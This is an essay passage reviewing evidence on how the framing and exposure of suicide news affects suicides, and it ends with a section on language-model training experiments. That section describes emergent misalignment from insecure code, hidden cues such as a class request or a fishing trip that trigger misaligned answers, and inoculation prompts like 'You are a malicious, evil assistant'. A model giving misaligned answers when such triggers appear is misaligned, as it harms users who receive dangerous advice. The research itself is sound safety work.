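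Chance is a poor explanation for a fall this large. If each of the 22 deaths were equally likely to happen in either half of the year, three or fewer would happen in the second half only about four times in 10,000. But the working group intervened after a steep rise, and unusually high numbers tend to fall even without intervention. The numbers stayed lower for five years, so this was not a brief lull, but it could have been a return to what was normal before 1984. There was also no comparison city. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review, found no other study of whether reporting guidance reduces suicides at a particular site.

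Accounts differ on what the newspapers agreed to do. According to Sonneck and colleagues, the newspapers agreed after the talks not to report suicides. *Suicide epidemics*, a study of newly emerging methods, describes guidelines that banned newspapers from reporting methods. The WHO writes that the guidelines reduced sensational reporting and that this "in turn" reduced deaths on the subway.

If the Vienna newspapers largely stopped printing stories about suicide, the sensational tone and method detail disappeared along with the articles. The fall in deaths would then be good evidence that printing fewer stories reduces deaths, but weak evidence that rewording them does.

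The WHO also credits the guidelines with a 20% fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate, but most of that fall must have come from deaths outside the subway. At Austria's 1980s rate of roughly 25 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a city of 1.5 million would have about 375 a year, so a 20% fall would mean 75 fewer. The drop on the subway from 19 to three per half-year is equivalent to 32 fewer a year. *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)* surveyed reports of suicide in Austria's two largest dailies and concluded that any media influence was substantial only for particular methods, which makes a large effect on all suicides less likely.

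A 2007 interrupted time series covered all of Austria. Belur and colleagues cite its main result, 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines (95% interval 13 to 149), particularly where the media campaign had the most reach. At a national rate of 25 per 100,000, 81 deaths would be about 4% of Austrian suicides, which is much more believable than 20%.

The regional pattern is the most persuasive part of this evidence. The fall was concentrated in the area where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers, whereas a general decline should have appeared elsewhere too. That area may have differed in other ways, such as access to treatment. *Suicide epidemics* reports that the researchers attributed the effect to changes in both the quality and the quantity of reporting, so this study can't separate the effect of framing from that of exposure either.

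### What changed in Toronto's newspapers

Canadian researchers have measured in more detail how newsrooms take up guidelines. In November 2015, suicide prevention experts began a campaign to improve reporting. They held two forums for journalists, spoke at conferences and published updated guidelines in January 2018. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared random samples of articles about suicide from Toronto's main news outlets, one from the six years before the campaign and one from November 2018 to October 2021.

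| Feature of the article | Before (450 articles) | After (218 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a method in the text | 52.7% | 17.9% |
| Describes a method in detail | 12.0% | 17.0% |
| Shows a photograph of the person who died | 17.1% | 0.5% |
| Gives a simplistic reason for the suicide | 8.7% | 20.6% |
| Lists community resources | 1.1% | 28.0% |
| Describes warning signs | 0.9% | 34.9% |
| Contains a message of hope | 4.2% | 11.0% |
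| Concerns a particular person's death or suicidality | 78.2% | 34.4% |

The share of articles mentioning a method fell from 52.7% to 17.9%, but the last row suggests that part of this fall came from a change of subject. Articles about research or public policy became more common, and they have less reason to mention a method. If only articles about a particular person mentioned one, the share of those articles that did so fell from 67% to 52%, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

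Detailed descriptions of a method became slightly more common, though the rise could easily be due to chance. Journalists seem to have dropped passing mentions of methods but kept the fuller accounts, which are probably more harmful. Simplistic explanations more than doubled, so journalists broke one of the main framing rules more often after the campaign than before it.

Sinyor and colleagues also classified all 3,065 articles from 2020 and 2021 by their overall story, which was someone's death or suicide attempt in 55% and someone's survival in 3.6%. They argue that a list of dos and don'ts can improve an article's details without changing its overall story. The rewritten item about the councillor fits this argument, since it follows nearly all the rules and is still about a death.

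Suicides in the Toronto area averaged 70.1 a month before November 2018 and 62.2 afterwards. After adjustment for unemployment, population and consumer prices, the time-series model estimated a reduction of 5.4 deaths a month, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The interval calculated from the published standard error runs from about 12 fewer deaths a month to one more.

The pandemic makes even this estimate hard to interpret. In the model, suicides were lower when unemployment was higher, the opposite of what one would normally expect, probably because unemployment jumped in 2020 while suicides did not rise. More than half of the period after the campaign falls in the pandemic, and the model can't fully separate the campaign's effect from the pandemic's.

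Results from other countries are similarly mixed. *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* found that Canadian broadsheets and Israeli tabloids both improved on most measures after campaigns aimed at journalists. The main exception was glorification of suicide, which was recorded in none of the Israeli articles from 2012 but was common in later ones. But the coders added this item partway through and applied it to only 120 of the 150 Israeli articles. Exactly 120 of those articles date from 2016 to 2019, so the coders may not have checked the 2012 articles for glorification, and there may have been no real rise.

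### Fifteen evaluations, pooled

In February 2026, Scotti Requena and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of what happens after guidelines appear. They found 15 studies from 11 countries or regions. Fourteen measured the quality of reporting, three measured suicides, and two of these measured both. For each recommendation, they divided the share of articles that followed it after the guidelines by the share that followed it before. A ratio above 1 means reporting improved. If 60% of articles left out the suicide method before the guidelines and 80% did afterwards, the ratio would be 1.33.

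| Recommendation | Studies | Ratio, after to before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Tell stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) |
| Take care with celebrity suicides | 5 | 1.79 (0.82 to 3.91) |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | 5 | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) |
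| Avoid top placement and repetition | 6 | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.12) |
| Leave out the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Leave out the place | 7 | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.38) |
| Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise | 11 | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Don't reduce suicide to a single cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) |
| Don't use photographs, footage or links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
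| Don't report a suicide note | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

Reporting showed statistically significant improvement on three recommendations: giving accurate facts, leaving out the method and not reducing suicide to a single cause. The first two results are fairly convincing. The evidence of improvement is weaker for the third, which is a framing rule. The interval for that result only just excludes 1, which could easily happen by chance somewhere in a table of 13 results. A test for small-study effects, a possible sign of publication bias, was also significant (p = 0.002).

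Prominence and repetition did not improve on average (ratio 0.98), though results varied widely between the six studies (I² = 92.8%). Guidelines therefore seem better at changing what an article contains than how many people see it.

All the studies of reporting compare articles from before and after guidelines were introduced, usually without a comparison country or newspaper that had none. Reporting might have improved anyway as public attitudes changed. We also can't assume that journalists read a guideline because it was published. Scotti Requena and colleagues wanted to compare well-promoted guidelines with neglected ones, but too few studies described how the guidelines were promoted. In an Australian study of advice on wording and images, Paton, Peprah and colleagues (2026) cite research from Spain and Australia suggesting that one-off training helps and that regular support for newsrooms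 works better.

The measurements are also rough, because deciding whether an article "oversimplifies" a suicide requires judgement and each team used its own definitions. Two validated scoring tools exist, the Risk of Imitative Suicide Scale and PRINTQUAL, but none of the 15 studies reported using either. Researchers could use a language model to apply one codebook to the articles from every country, if they first checked its scores against those of trained readers.

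For suicides, the pooled rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is compatible with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. I² was 98.6%, so the three results differ far more than chance would explain, and their average poorly predicts what would happen in any particular country. Austria had the largest reduction.

The three studies contain less independent evidence than they appear to. One is Austrian, and the other two are from Ontario, the first evaluating the 2009 Canadian guidelines and the second their 2018 update. The first Ontario study's "after" period runs from 2009 to 2015, and the second's "before" period runs from 2010 to 2018. The two periods therefore share most of their deaths, which count as the result of guidelines in the first study and as the baseline in the second.

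The pooled figure also appears to compare average rates before and after the guidelines without adjusting for long-term trends, although the original studies did adjust for them. In Austria, that means comparing the 17 years before the guidelines with the 18 years after. Any decline in suicides over those decades, whatever its cause, would count as a benefit of the guidelines.

Even a worthwhile benefit would be very hard to see in such data. Suppose a country has four widely publicised celebrity suicides a year, and each raises suicides by 10% for a month. Together they add about 3% to the annual total. Guidelines that prevented half of this increase would reduce annual suicides by about 1.6%, a rate ratio of 0.98. In a country with 1,000 suicides a year, that would be 16 fewer deaths. Sinyor and colleagues cite an estimate that Australia's guidelines prevented more than 100 suicides over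 five years. That is more than 20 a year, but still under 1% of the roughly 3,000 suicides there annually. The pooled interval is much too wide to confirm or exclude effects of this size.

The WHO was much more confident in 2023. It wrote that the Vienna guidelines "resulted in" better reporting and fewer deaths, and that reports which follow guidelines do not usually lead to further suicides. Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude only that guidelines are unlikely to cause harm and may do some good. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends more on the evidence that publicity and method detail are harmful than on the three studies of deaths, whose interval doesn't exclude a rise.

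### Journalists' objections

Some journalists have resisted the guidelines, and Scotti Requena and colleagues think this partly explains why the guidelines achieved less in Canada. In April 2014, Canadian journalists published their own guide, *Mindset*. It agreed with the international guidelines on some points, such as leaving out details of methods and telling readers where to find help. But it dismissed concerns about contagion as not "borne out in the long run by independent statistics". It also urged journalists not to avoid the subject of suicide and suggested that they cover it the way they cover murder.

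Sinyor and colleagues found no reduction in harmful content in the months after the guide came out. Articles more often described a method in detail, gave a simplistic reason or presented suicide as inevitable, but they also mentioned alternatives to suicide and warning signs more often. This kind of comparison can't show that the guide caused these changes, especially because Robin Williams died during the same months.

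The journalists later changed their position. The latest edition of *Mindset* calls contagion "a clinical concern supported by robust evidence", particularly after a celebrity's death. One of the original guide's main authors helped write the psychiatrists' 2018 guidelines, and the researchers in turn contributed to *Mindset*. Sinyor and colleagues suspect this cooperation explains why reporting improved more clearly after 2018, when journalists were no longer getting conflicting advice.

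The 2014 guide was wrong about celebrity suicides, because there was already good evidence that deaths rose after them. Journalists have a stronger case when they doubt particular rules. There is little evidence for many of the framing rules, and some advice relies on expert opinion because there are no better data. Paton and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements, see a summary of everyone's ratings and rate the disputed statements again. Forty experts based in Australia, including professional communicators and people with personal experience of suicide or mental illness, endorsed 70 of 106 statements about words and images. Their agreement is a sensible basis for avoiding language that hurts people, but it can't show that the language affects suicides.

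Another objection is that guidelines lead to silence about a major cause of death. The WHO replies that it expects journalists to report newsworthy suicides, and that talking openly about suicide does not lead people to take their lives. Its advice is consistent with this. But if Vienna's newspapers agreed to stop reporting suicides, then the WHO's favourite example, the most celebrated success of the guidelines, was achieved through silence. Newspapers could meet much of the objection by covering suicide as a public health problem while saying little about individual deaths.

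Journalists also worry that treating suicide as a special subject adds to the shame around it. The WHO wants to reduce stigma too, because stigma keeps people from seeking help, so it advises against "committed suicide" and encourages interviews with people who have recovered. Its advice to keep the word "suicide" out of headlines is harder to reconcile with that aim. The Toronto content study found no association between naming suicide in the headline and later deaths, so this rule may reduce openness more than it improves safety.

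Press freedom is the hardest objection to answer with data. The guidelines are voluntary, so they don't restrict what a newspaper may legally print, but a professional code can put pressure on its editor. The WHO accepts that the public has a "right to know" and wants journalists to balance it against the risk of harm. *Suicide epidemics* also calls for a balance.

The balance between preventing harm and informing the public depends on which facts a journalist would have to leave out. Readers rarely need to know how someone died, and the evidence that describing the method causes harm is relatively good, so the press loses little by omitting it. Readers more often need to know about causes. If several people have died by suicide in a badly run prison, leaving out the conditions there would protect the people responsible. The WHO advises caution when reporting suicides in prisons and other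 institutions, but a journalist can investigate the staffing, the missed warnings and the official response without describing any of the deaths or presenting the prison as their only cause.

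## Whether framing explains the findings, or exposure does

Journalists can follow the rules on prominence and method detail by printing less. The rules on framing ask them to change how they present what they do print, and the case for those rules depends on four premises:

1. Coverage of a suicide causes further suicides.
2. It does so partly by changing readers' attitudes to suicide, and not only by telling them about a method.
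3. Framing changes those attitudes even when exposure and the facts in the report stay the same.
4. The change is large and lasting enough to affect what people do.

If all four premises are true, rewording reports could prevent deaths. If only premise 1 is true, guidelines could still prevent deaths, but mainly through their rules on exposure and method detail.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 has good support when a celebrity has died, because suicides rise within days of the news. This evidence is observational, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues list the inability to test causality as a limitation of their meta-analysis. Hoffman and Bearman's theory that any exciting news disrupts people's lives is compatible with the news causing deaths, but if they are right, the framing of the news may matter very little.

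Premise 2, that coverage works partly through attitudes, is plausible but unproven. The usual argument for it is that total suicides rise after coverage, not only those by the reported method. But a reminder of a method could also raise the total by turning a suicidal thought into an attempt, without changing anyone's view of suicide. After Robin Williams's death, suicides by all other methods together were only 3% above the forecast.

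Research on copycat crime also suggests caution. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) summarises work by Surette, who concluded that offenders learn methods from the media more often than they get motives from it. If suicide is similar, method detail matters more than framing. But suicide may differ, because many people with suicidal thoughts are ambivalent, and a slight change of attitude could matter more to them than to someone planning a robbery.

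Psychologists have tested premise 3, on framing, in a few experiments. *Dangerous Words?* (Anestis, Bryan and colleagues, 2015) compared people who read an article about a suicide that broke reporting guidelines, the same article without the violations, or an article about a death from cancer. Mood and suicidality were measured immediately afterwards and over the next month. Anestis and colleagues concluded that some guidelines may be unnecessary. Among people at risk of suicide, some violations may even have been associated with a lower likelihood of a future attempt. But guideline violations can include method detail as well as framing, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate framing.

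Two other experiments found almost no effect from reading about suicide. In *Media reporting on suicide*, Williams and Witte randomly assigned people to read one of three articles. Reading about a suicide had no effect, with a few minor exceptions, whether or not the article included facts about suicide and sources of help. In *Effects of exposure to multiple, graphic suicide news articles*, Williams, Gauthier and Witte gave 420 people either several articles about suicide or several neutral ones. The groups did not differ significantly on questionnaires or on a test of how readily people associate themselves with death.

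These results don't favour exposure over framing. Williams and colleagues varied exposure, from no suicide articles to several graphic ones, and found no measurable difference either. More likely, such experiments miss whatever causes the extra deaths. At the worldwide suicide rate, a 13% rise is about one extra death per million people in a month. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies, cited by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, put the figure at 2.6 per million. If coverage seriously affects so few people, a sample of 420 would probably include none of them. The experiments also have mixed results. The same review cites others in which suicide stories worsened mood, self-esteem and suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had considered suicide before.

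Newspaper studies conflict on at least one kind of framing. In Toronto, suicides tended to fall after articles that described the dead person unfavourably. In the American study of teenage suicide clusters, clusters were more likely when newspapers mentioned the dead person's unfavourable characteristics, according to Live Science's *Teen Suicide Clusters Linked to Newspaper Reports*.

Premise 4, that the change is enough to affect behaviour, has the least evidence. Even the trials of recovery stories measured only suicidal thoughts, mostly within minutes of reading.

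### What each kind of study controlled

An ideal test of framing would hold exposure constant, change the framing without changing the facts, assign people at random and measure behaviour. The table compares the main lines of evidence with that standard.

| Evidence | Exposure held constant | Framing changed, facts kept | Random assignment | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide counts after celebrity deaths and front-page stories | No | No | No | Yes, deaths |
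| Content studies in Austria and Toronto | Partly, by statistical adjustment | No | No | Yes, deaths |
| Teenage clusters in the United States | No | No | No | Yes, deaths |
| Austrian newspapers from 1819 to 1899 | No | No | No | Yes, deaths |
| Hospital admissions in Tokyo | No | No | No | Yes, attempts |
| Logic's song, *13 Reasons Why* and the German drama | No | No | No | Yes, deaths |
| Vienna and later evaluations of guidelines | No | No, many rules at once | No | Deaths in a few |
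| Trials of recovery stories | Yes | No, usually a different topic | Yes | No |
| Expert interview with or without past suicidal thoughts | Yes | No, one version adds a fact | Yes | No |
| Interview stressing that suicide is common or that it is preventable | Yes | Nearly | Yes | No |
| Article with or without guideline violations | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, mood and suicidality |
| Article with or without sources of help | Yes | No, one version adds information | Yes | No |
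| Several suicide articles or several neutral ones | No, exposure was the thing tested | No | Yes | No |

No line of evidence meets all four conditions. Till and colleagues came closest to changing framing alone. They varied only an interview's headlines and highlighted quotations, and found no difference in suicidal thoughts.

The evidence for exposure is better, though also imperfect. Live Science reports that in the cluster study, heavily covered suicides did not differ in method or location from suicides that got little coverage. This makes it less likely that more dramatic deaths caused both the extra coverage and the clusters. The researchers still say they cannot show causality.

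### The 13% and the word "sensationalist"

The WHO presents the main finding of the 2020 meta-analysis as if it were about framing. In its 2023 evidence review, an annex to the guidelines, it writes that suicides rise by an average of 13% in the one to two months after "sensationalist" reporting of a celebrity's suicide. The meta-analysis did not test the effect of sensationalism, because, as Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues state, none of the studies they included assessed the quality of the reports against media recommendations. The 13% is an average over all the reports, some of which were probably sensational and others restrained.

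The annex also says that reporting inconsistent with best practice can increase suicides, and it cites five reviews, including the meta-analysis, in support. It calls the underlying studies high-quality, but the meta-analysis rated all 20 studies in its main results at moderate risk of bias.

Niederkrotenthaler had a leading role in both documents, so this is unlikely to be a simple misreading. The annex may assume, reasonably, that coverage of celebrity suicides is usually sensational. The meta-analysis suggests that mixing good and bad reports could hide a larger effect of the bad ones. For example, if half the coverage followed the guidelines and did no harm, the other half would have to raise suicides by 26% to produce an average of 13%. But the average would also be 13% if restrained and sensational reports each raised suicides by that amount.

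The annex's wording could lead an editor to conclude that a restrained report on a celebrity's suicide is safe to run on the front page all week, which none of the 14 studies behind the figure tested.

### Bandura's films

Experiments on other kinds of behaviour can hold exposure constant more easily. In one of the best known, published in 1965, the psychologist Albert Bandura showed 66 nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Every child saw the same attack, followed by one of three endings. In one, as Texas Wesleyan University describes it, a second adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion". In another the attacker was punished, and in the third the attacker was neither praised nor punished.

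Each child then spent time alone with the doll, without instructions. According to a Macmillan textbook, children who had seen the punishment were much less likely to copy the attack than the others. Then the experimenter offered snacks and stickers for every act the children could reproduce. Nearly all of them now copied the adult, regardless of which ending they had seen. *Albert Bandura*, an account of his work from the University of Texas at El Paso, explains this as the difference between learning a behaviour and performing it. The punishment had made the children less willing to copy the attack, but they had learned it just as well.

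If newspaper readers respond in the same way, a disapproving report that describes a method would make them less inclined to use it, but they would still learn it. They might remember it later in a crisis, when the disapproval no longer deterred them. Careful framing would then be a poor substitute for leaving out method detail.

The experiment meets three of the four conditions in the table. It held exposure constant, assigned children at random and measured behaviour. But Bandura varied the film's ending, which changed the facts of the story as well as the framing. The newspaper equivalent would be reporting either that a death had led to an official inquiry or that it had changed nothing.

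The rewarded test also had about 22 children for each ending, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in learning. Hitting an inflatable doll is harmless, and the children may have thought that the adults expected it. But Bandura had used a similar design with 80 children in 1963, so the method did not rest on a single experiment. In later experiments, preschool children again copied choices they saw rewarded, but not when those outcomes conflicted with their own experience. A reader's own experience of a crisis might likewise outweigh anything in an article.

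### Signs in the Petrified Forest

Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested wording on adult visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona who did not know they were in an experiment. Visitors sometimes take pieces of fossilised wood, and according to the park's own signs, these thefts amounted to 14 tons a year. The researchers suspected that such signs make theft seem normal, much as talk of a "suicide epidemic" might do for suicide.

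Over five weekends, the researchers put up four different signs at the start of three paths and laid out 20 marked pieces of wood along each path. Every two hours, they counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. In total, 2,655 visitors passed through.

| Message on the sign | Picture | Pieces taken | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | Three visitors taking wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
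| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Three visitors admiring wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | One visitor admiring wood | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | One visitor taking wood, crossed out in red | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

Visitors took nearly five times as large a share of the wood when the sign said many others had taken some as when it asked them not to. This famous comparison changes the facts on the sign as well as the framing. The two polite requests are a better test of framing, because "please leave" and "please don't remove" ask for the same thing. Their theft rates, 5.33% and 1.67%, differed significantly (p = 0.015), although the pictures on the signs differed too. Theft rates did not differ significantly between the two signs about past visitors (p = 0.166).

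The significance tests probably make the results look firmer than they are, because they treat every piece of wood as independent when one family could take several. The experiment also lost 60 pieces to a rainstorm during a single two-hour period. That is the total for all three paths combined, so all three probably had the same sign at the same time. Each message would then have been up for only four or five periods, and one unusual busload of visitors could have changed its result.

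Popular accounts also claim that the sign about past thieves was worse than no sign. A blog post, Isegoria's *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood*, gives a theft rate of 2.92% without a sign, and a caption in a Macmillan textbook repeats the comparison. The 2006 paper doesn't report a condition without a sign, though the study could have included one. Its schedule planned 25 two-hour periods with 60 pieces each, or 1,500 pieces, and the four signs account for only 1,200 of them. But if 2.92% is right, even "please leave the wood in the park" nearly doubled theft, which is hard to believe and suggests that chance had a large influence on these figures.

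Another field experiment in the same park found that signs helped. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* reports a theft rate of 2.1% in the control condition and about 1.4% with each of three measures, which were a sign, a signed pledge and a uniformed volunteer. Evidence for the theory behind the 2006 signs is also mixed. *A focus theory of normative conduct*, in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the littering experiments on which the theory was based. People again littered less in clean places, but another of the original effects was reversed.

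Even the park's theft problem may have been exaggerated. CBS News' *On The Trail* reports that rangers used to say they lost a ton of wood a month, until they found that nobody knew where the number came from. Staff then compared about 200 old photographs, some from the 1880s, with new ones of the same places. The radio station KNAU (2018) reported that visitors had barely disturbed the wood and that the park took down its signs about rampant theft. The old signs had made a rare behaviour sound common, though this doesn't invalidate the comparison between signs. In the experiment, at most 55 of the 2,655 visitors (about 2%) took a marked piece.

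Cialdini and colleagues connect their findings to suicide prevention by citing a programme that told New Jersey teenagers how many adolescents die by suicide. Afterwards, participants were more likely to see suicide as a possible solution to their problems. That result conflicts with the trial by Till and colleagues, in which readers came to think suicide was more common but did not have more suicidal thoughts. Teenagers in a classroom may respond differently from adults who read one article.

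A later experiment on lying meets all four conditions. In *Requiem for a Nudge*, Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi (2020) asked 1,200 people online to think of a number from one to six, roll a digital die and say whether the two matched. Participants earned a bonus for each match they reported, and nobody could check their answers. Beforehand, some read that most earlier participants had been honest and others read that a minority had been dishonest, which is the same fact in two frames. Other groups read what earlier participants approved of, again in two frames, and a control group read neither kind of message.

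Honest answers would have produced matches about 17% of the time. Participants claimed them 45.1% of the time in the control group and between 41.4% and 46.7% in the other four groups, with no significant differences. In a follow-up with 217 people, the messages did not change how acceptable people thought lying was. The attempt therefore failed at the stage described in premise 3. The framing didn't change attitudes, so there was no reason for behaviour to change. Some participants misremembered the message conveniently, for example by recalling a dishonest minority as a majority. Those who failed the memory check claimed more matches.

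The experiment shows that a change of wording that looks important to a researcher can have no effect on what people do. It doesn't show that framing never works, because a single sentence about strangers is a weak influence and a few cents are a small temptation.

### Is suicide reporting the strongest human case?

Studies of suicide reporting have three advantages over these experiments as evidence that words affect behaviour. They measure deaths, a far more serious outcome than missing wood, and they use official records that cover whole populations instead of a few hundred volunteers. Their findings also go in both directions, with more suicides after celebrity deaths and apparently fewer after Logic's song. Mohiyeddini calls suicide the best-established imitation effect. By comparison, research on mass killings is divided. One study found that they cluster in time, another found no clustering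 beyond chance, and a third found that news coverage had little detectable short-term effect on them.

These findings are good evidence that published stories can influence whether people die by suicide, but much weaker evidence that framing can. Suicides rose after celebrity deaths and fell after the song, but those stories differed in what happened, whom it happened to, and how much publicity they received. Nobody has compared suicides after two framings of the same event with equal exposure.

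The comparison of two polite requests in the Petrified Forest tests framing alone more directly than any suicide study based on death counts, although the behaviour is trivial and the result uncertain. Exposure, the person portrayed and method detail could explain most of the findings on suicide. Framing may well add to their effects, but nobody has measured by how much.

### A study that could decide it

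Researchers could stay within ethical limits by starting with reports that already follow the WHO's rules on method, place, prominence and sources of help, and trying to improve the framing. No reader would then get anything worse than ordinary careful reporting. For example, both versions of the item about the county councillor could mention her dispute with colleagues. One would state it neutrally, as many newspapers do now. The other would present the dispute as something people get through with support, and her death as a loss.

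Researchers could begin with a trial that varies framing and exposure separately. Half of the participants would read the neutral version and half the improved one, and in each group some would read the report once and others on five days. The researchers would exclude anyone at imminent risk, offer support to everyone else, and measure suicidal thoughts after a week and after a month. They would need about 3,100 participants to detect a framing effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is half the pooled effect of recovery stories in vulnerable people. The trial would show whether framing changes suicidal thoughts and whether repetition matters more, but it would not measure deaths.

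To measure the effect of framing on deaths, researchers could work with regional newspapers. All the newspapers would first agree to the same limits on placement, repetition and method detail. They would then receive training in framing, one region at a time and in random order, until every region had received it. The researchers would record how many people read each report, because a new headline can change exposure as well as framing. They would count suicides for at least two weeks after each widely reported death, since the WHO says the increase in suicides usually peaks within three days and levels off by about two weeks.

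Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose the usual coverage of a celebrity's suicide raises suicides by 13% and better framing halves the rise. By the formula used earlier for a trial with two equal groups, researchers would need about 8,900 deaths in the periods after such coverage, and more because people in the same region are not independent. In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, that means following at least nine celebrity deaths for a month each. Readers would also see the news on television and social media, which would shrink the difference between regions. Several countries would probably have to take part for years. Hospital visits after suicide attempts would be a useful second outcome because they are more common than deaths.

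If framing matters, suicides should rise less in the trained regions after equally prominent coverage of the same death, and the difference should be largest where most people read the newspapers. If only exposure matters, training should make no difference, and suicides should rise most where the most people saw the story.

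## What experiments on language models show about the framing of harmful text

Because researchers choose every word of a language model's training text, they can train two copies of a model on the same harmful passages in different contexts, then ask each copy the same questions hundreds of times. Nobody has managed this comparison with newspaper readers. The experiments can't show how people respond to framing, because a model learns by a much simpler rule than a reader does. But they are directly relevant to recontextualization, which means rewriting or annotating harmful training text to change its framing instead of deleting it.

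### Where framing enters the training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For a passage of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, that follows some earlier text x, the loss is:

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

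Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, based on everything before it, and Σ adds up one term for each token. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to make the actual tokens more probable.

The formula does not depend on whether a passage is good or bad. *Two to Tango* (2026) writes out this loss for harmful replies and warns that reducing it trains a model toward harmful behaviour. Framing enters the formula only as context, to the right of the vertical bar, where it affects which words the model learns to expect next.

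Suppose a web page contains this bad advice: "To get a refund, tell the shop that the parcel never arrived." A developer could change it in three ways.

| Version | Training text | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before | "The next sentence recommends fraud. To get a refund, tell the shop that the parcel never arrived." | The bad advice, after a warning |
| Warning after | "To get a refund, tell the shop that the parcel never arrived. That is fraud." | The bad advice, without a warning, and then a warning |
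| Rewritten | "To get a refund, tell the shop what really happened to the parcel. Claiming that it never arrived is fraud." | Honest advice, and then disapproval of the trick |

Suppose a user types "To get a refund, tell the shop". If the warning came after the advice in the training text, the model was trained directly to continue with the lie. The warning can't change those predictions, because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. At best, the model learns to add a warning after giving the bad advice.

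If the warning came first, the model was trained to give the bad advice only after a warning. It can reduce its loss by learning that harmful text follows warnings, and this may leave its behaviour unchanged when there is no warning. Only the rewritten version trains the model to continue the user's opening with different words.

In practice the separation is incomplete, because the model uses the same parameters to make predictions in every context. Training on text that carries a warning therefore also changes, to some extent, how the model behaves when there is no warning. Most of the experiments on labels in effect measure the size of this change.

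### Insecure code, requested for a class

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, giving false answers to factual questions and offering dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions or interests of the people a model should serve.

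As a control, Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same assistant replies, but with the user explicitly asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the request explains the insecure code without assuming that the assistant is malicious.

Few experiments come this close to changing only the framing, since the harmful text and its amount stayed the same. Arguably the facts changed too, because giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it is a different event from giving it to a customer who doesn't know about the flaws. Still, the result shows that the same harmful text can have very different effects on a model depending on what comes before it.

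The protection was incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, seven times on the same teaching conversations. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But when the researchers put the same questions inside a request that resembled the training conversations, from a user preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models they had fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same requests, so the request format alone was not the cause.

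GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, had a rate of only 0.3% under the teaching request. A change of framing can therefore protect one model much better than a related one.

The GPT-4.1 result is what we would expect from the loss formula if a model learns that harmful replies follow talk of a class. Unlabelled text can also contain a cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a bored user mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Any feature that distinguishes the harmful text, including a warning, can become a cue for harmful behaviour.

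### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers deliberately use this by adding an instruction to the fine-tuning examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing it when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues report that in one such experiment, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code on the standard questions. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues explain in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction already makes the bad behaviour likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Only instructions whose meaning fitted the behaviour worked.

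Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) sketch a mathematical model of the mechanism in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In a simplified example, an assistant flatters users in 10% of its replies, or in 70% if a developer instructs it to, and every reply in the fine-tuning data is flattering. Without the instruction, training has to raise flattery by 90 percentage points. If the instruction is included during training, flattery has to rise by only 30 points. If half of that change carries over to ordinary use, flattery there rises by 15 points, to 25%. If all of it carries over, flattery rises to 40%, still far below the 100% reached by training without the instruction.

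If this account is right, instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should protect better, and Wichers and colleagues found such a correlation. A mild label may therefore give little protection. In *Inoculation Adapters*, a 2026 study of an alternative method, the instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers wrote ten versions of one instruction and kept the best, which told the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor.

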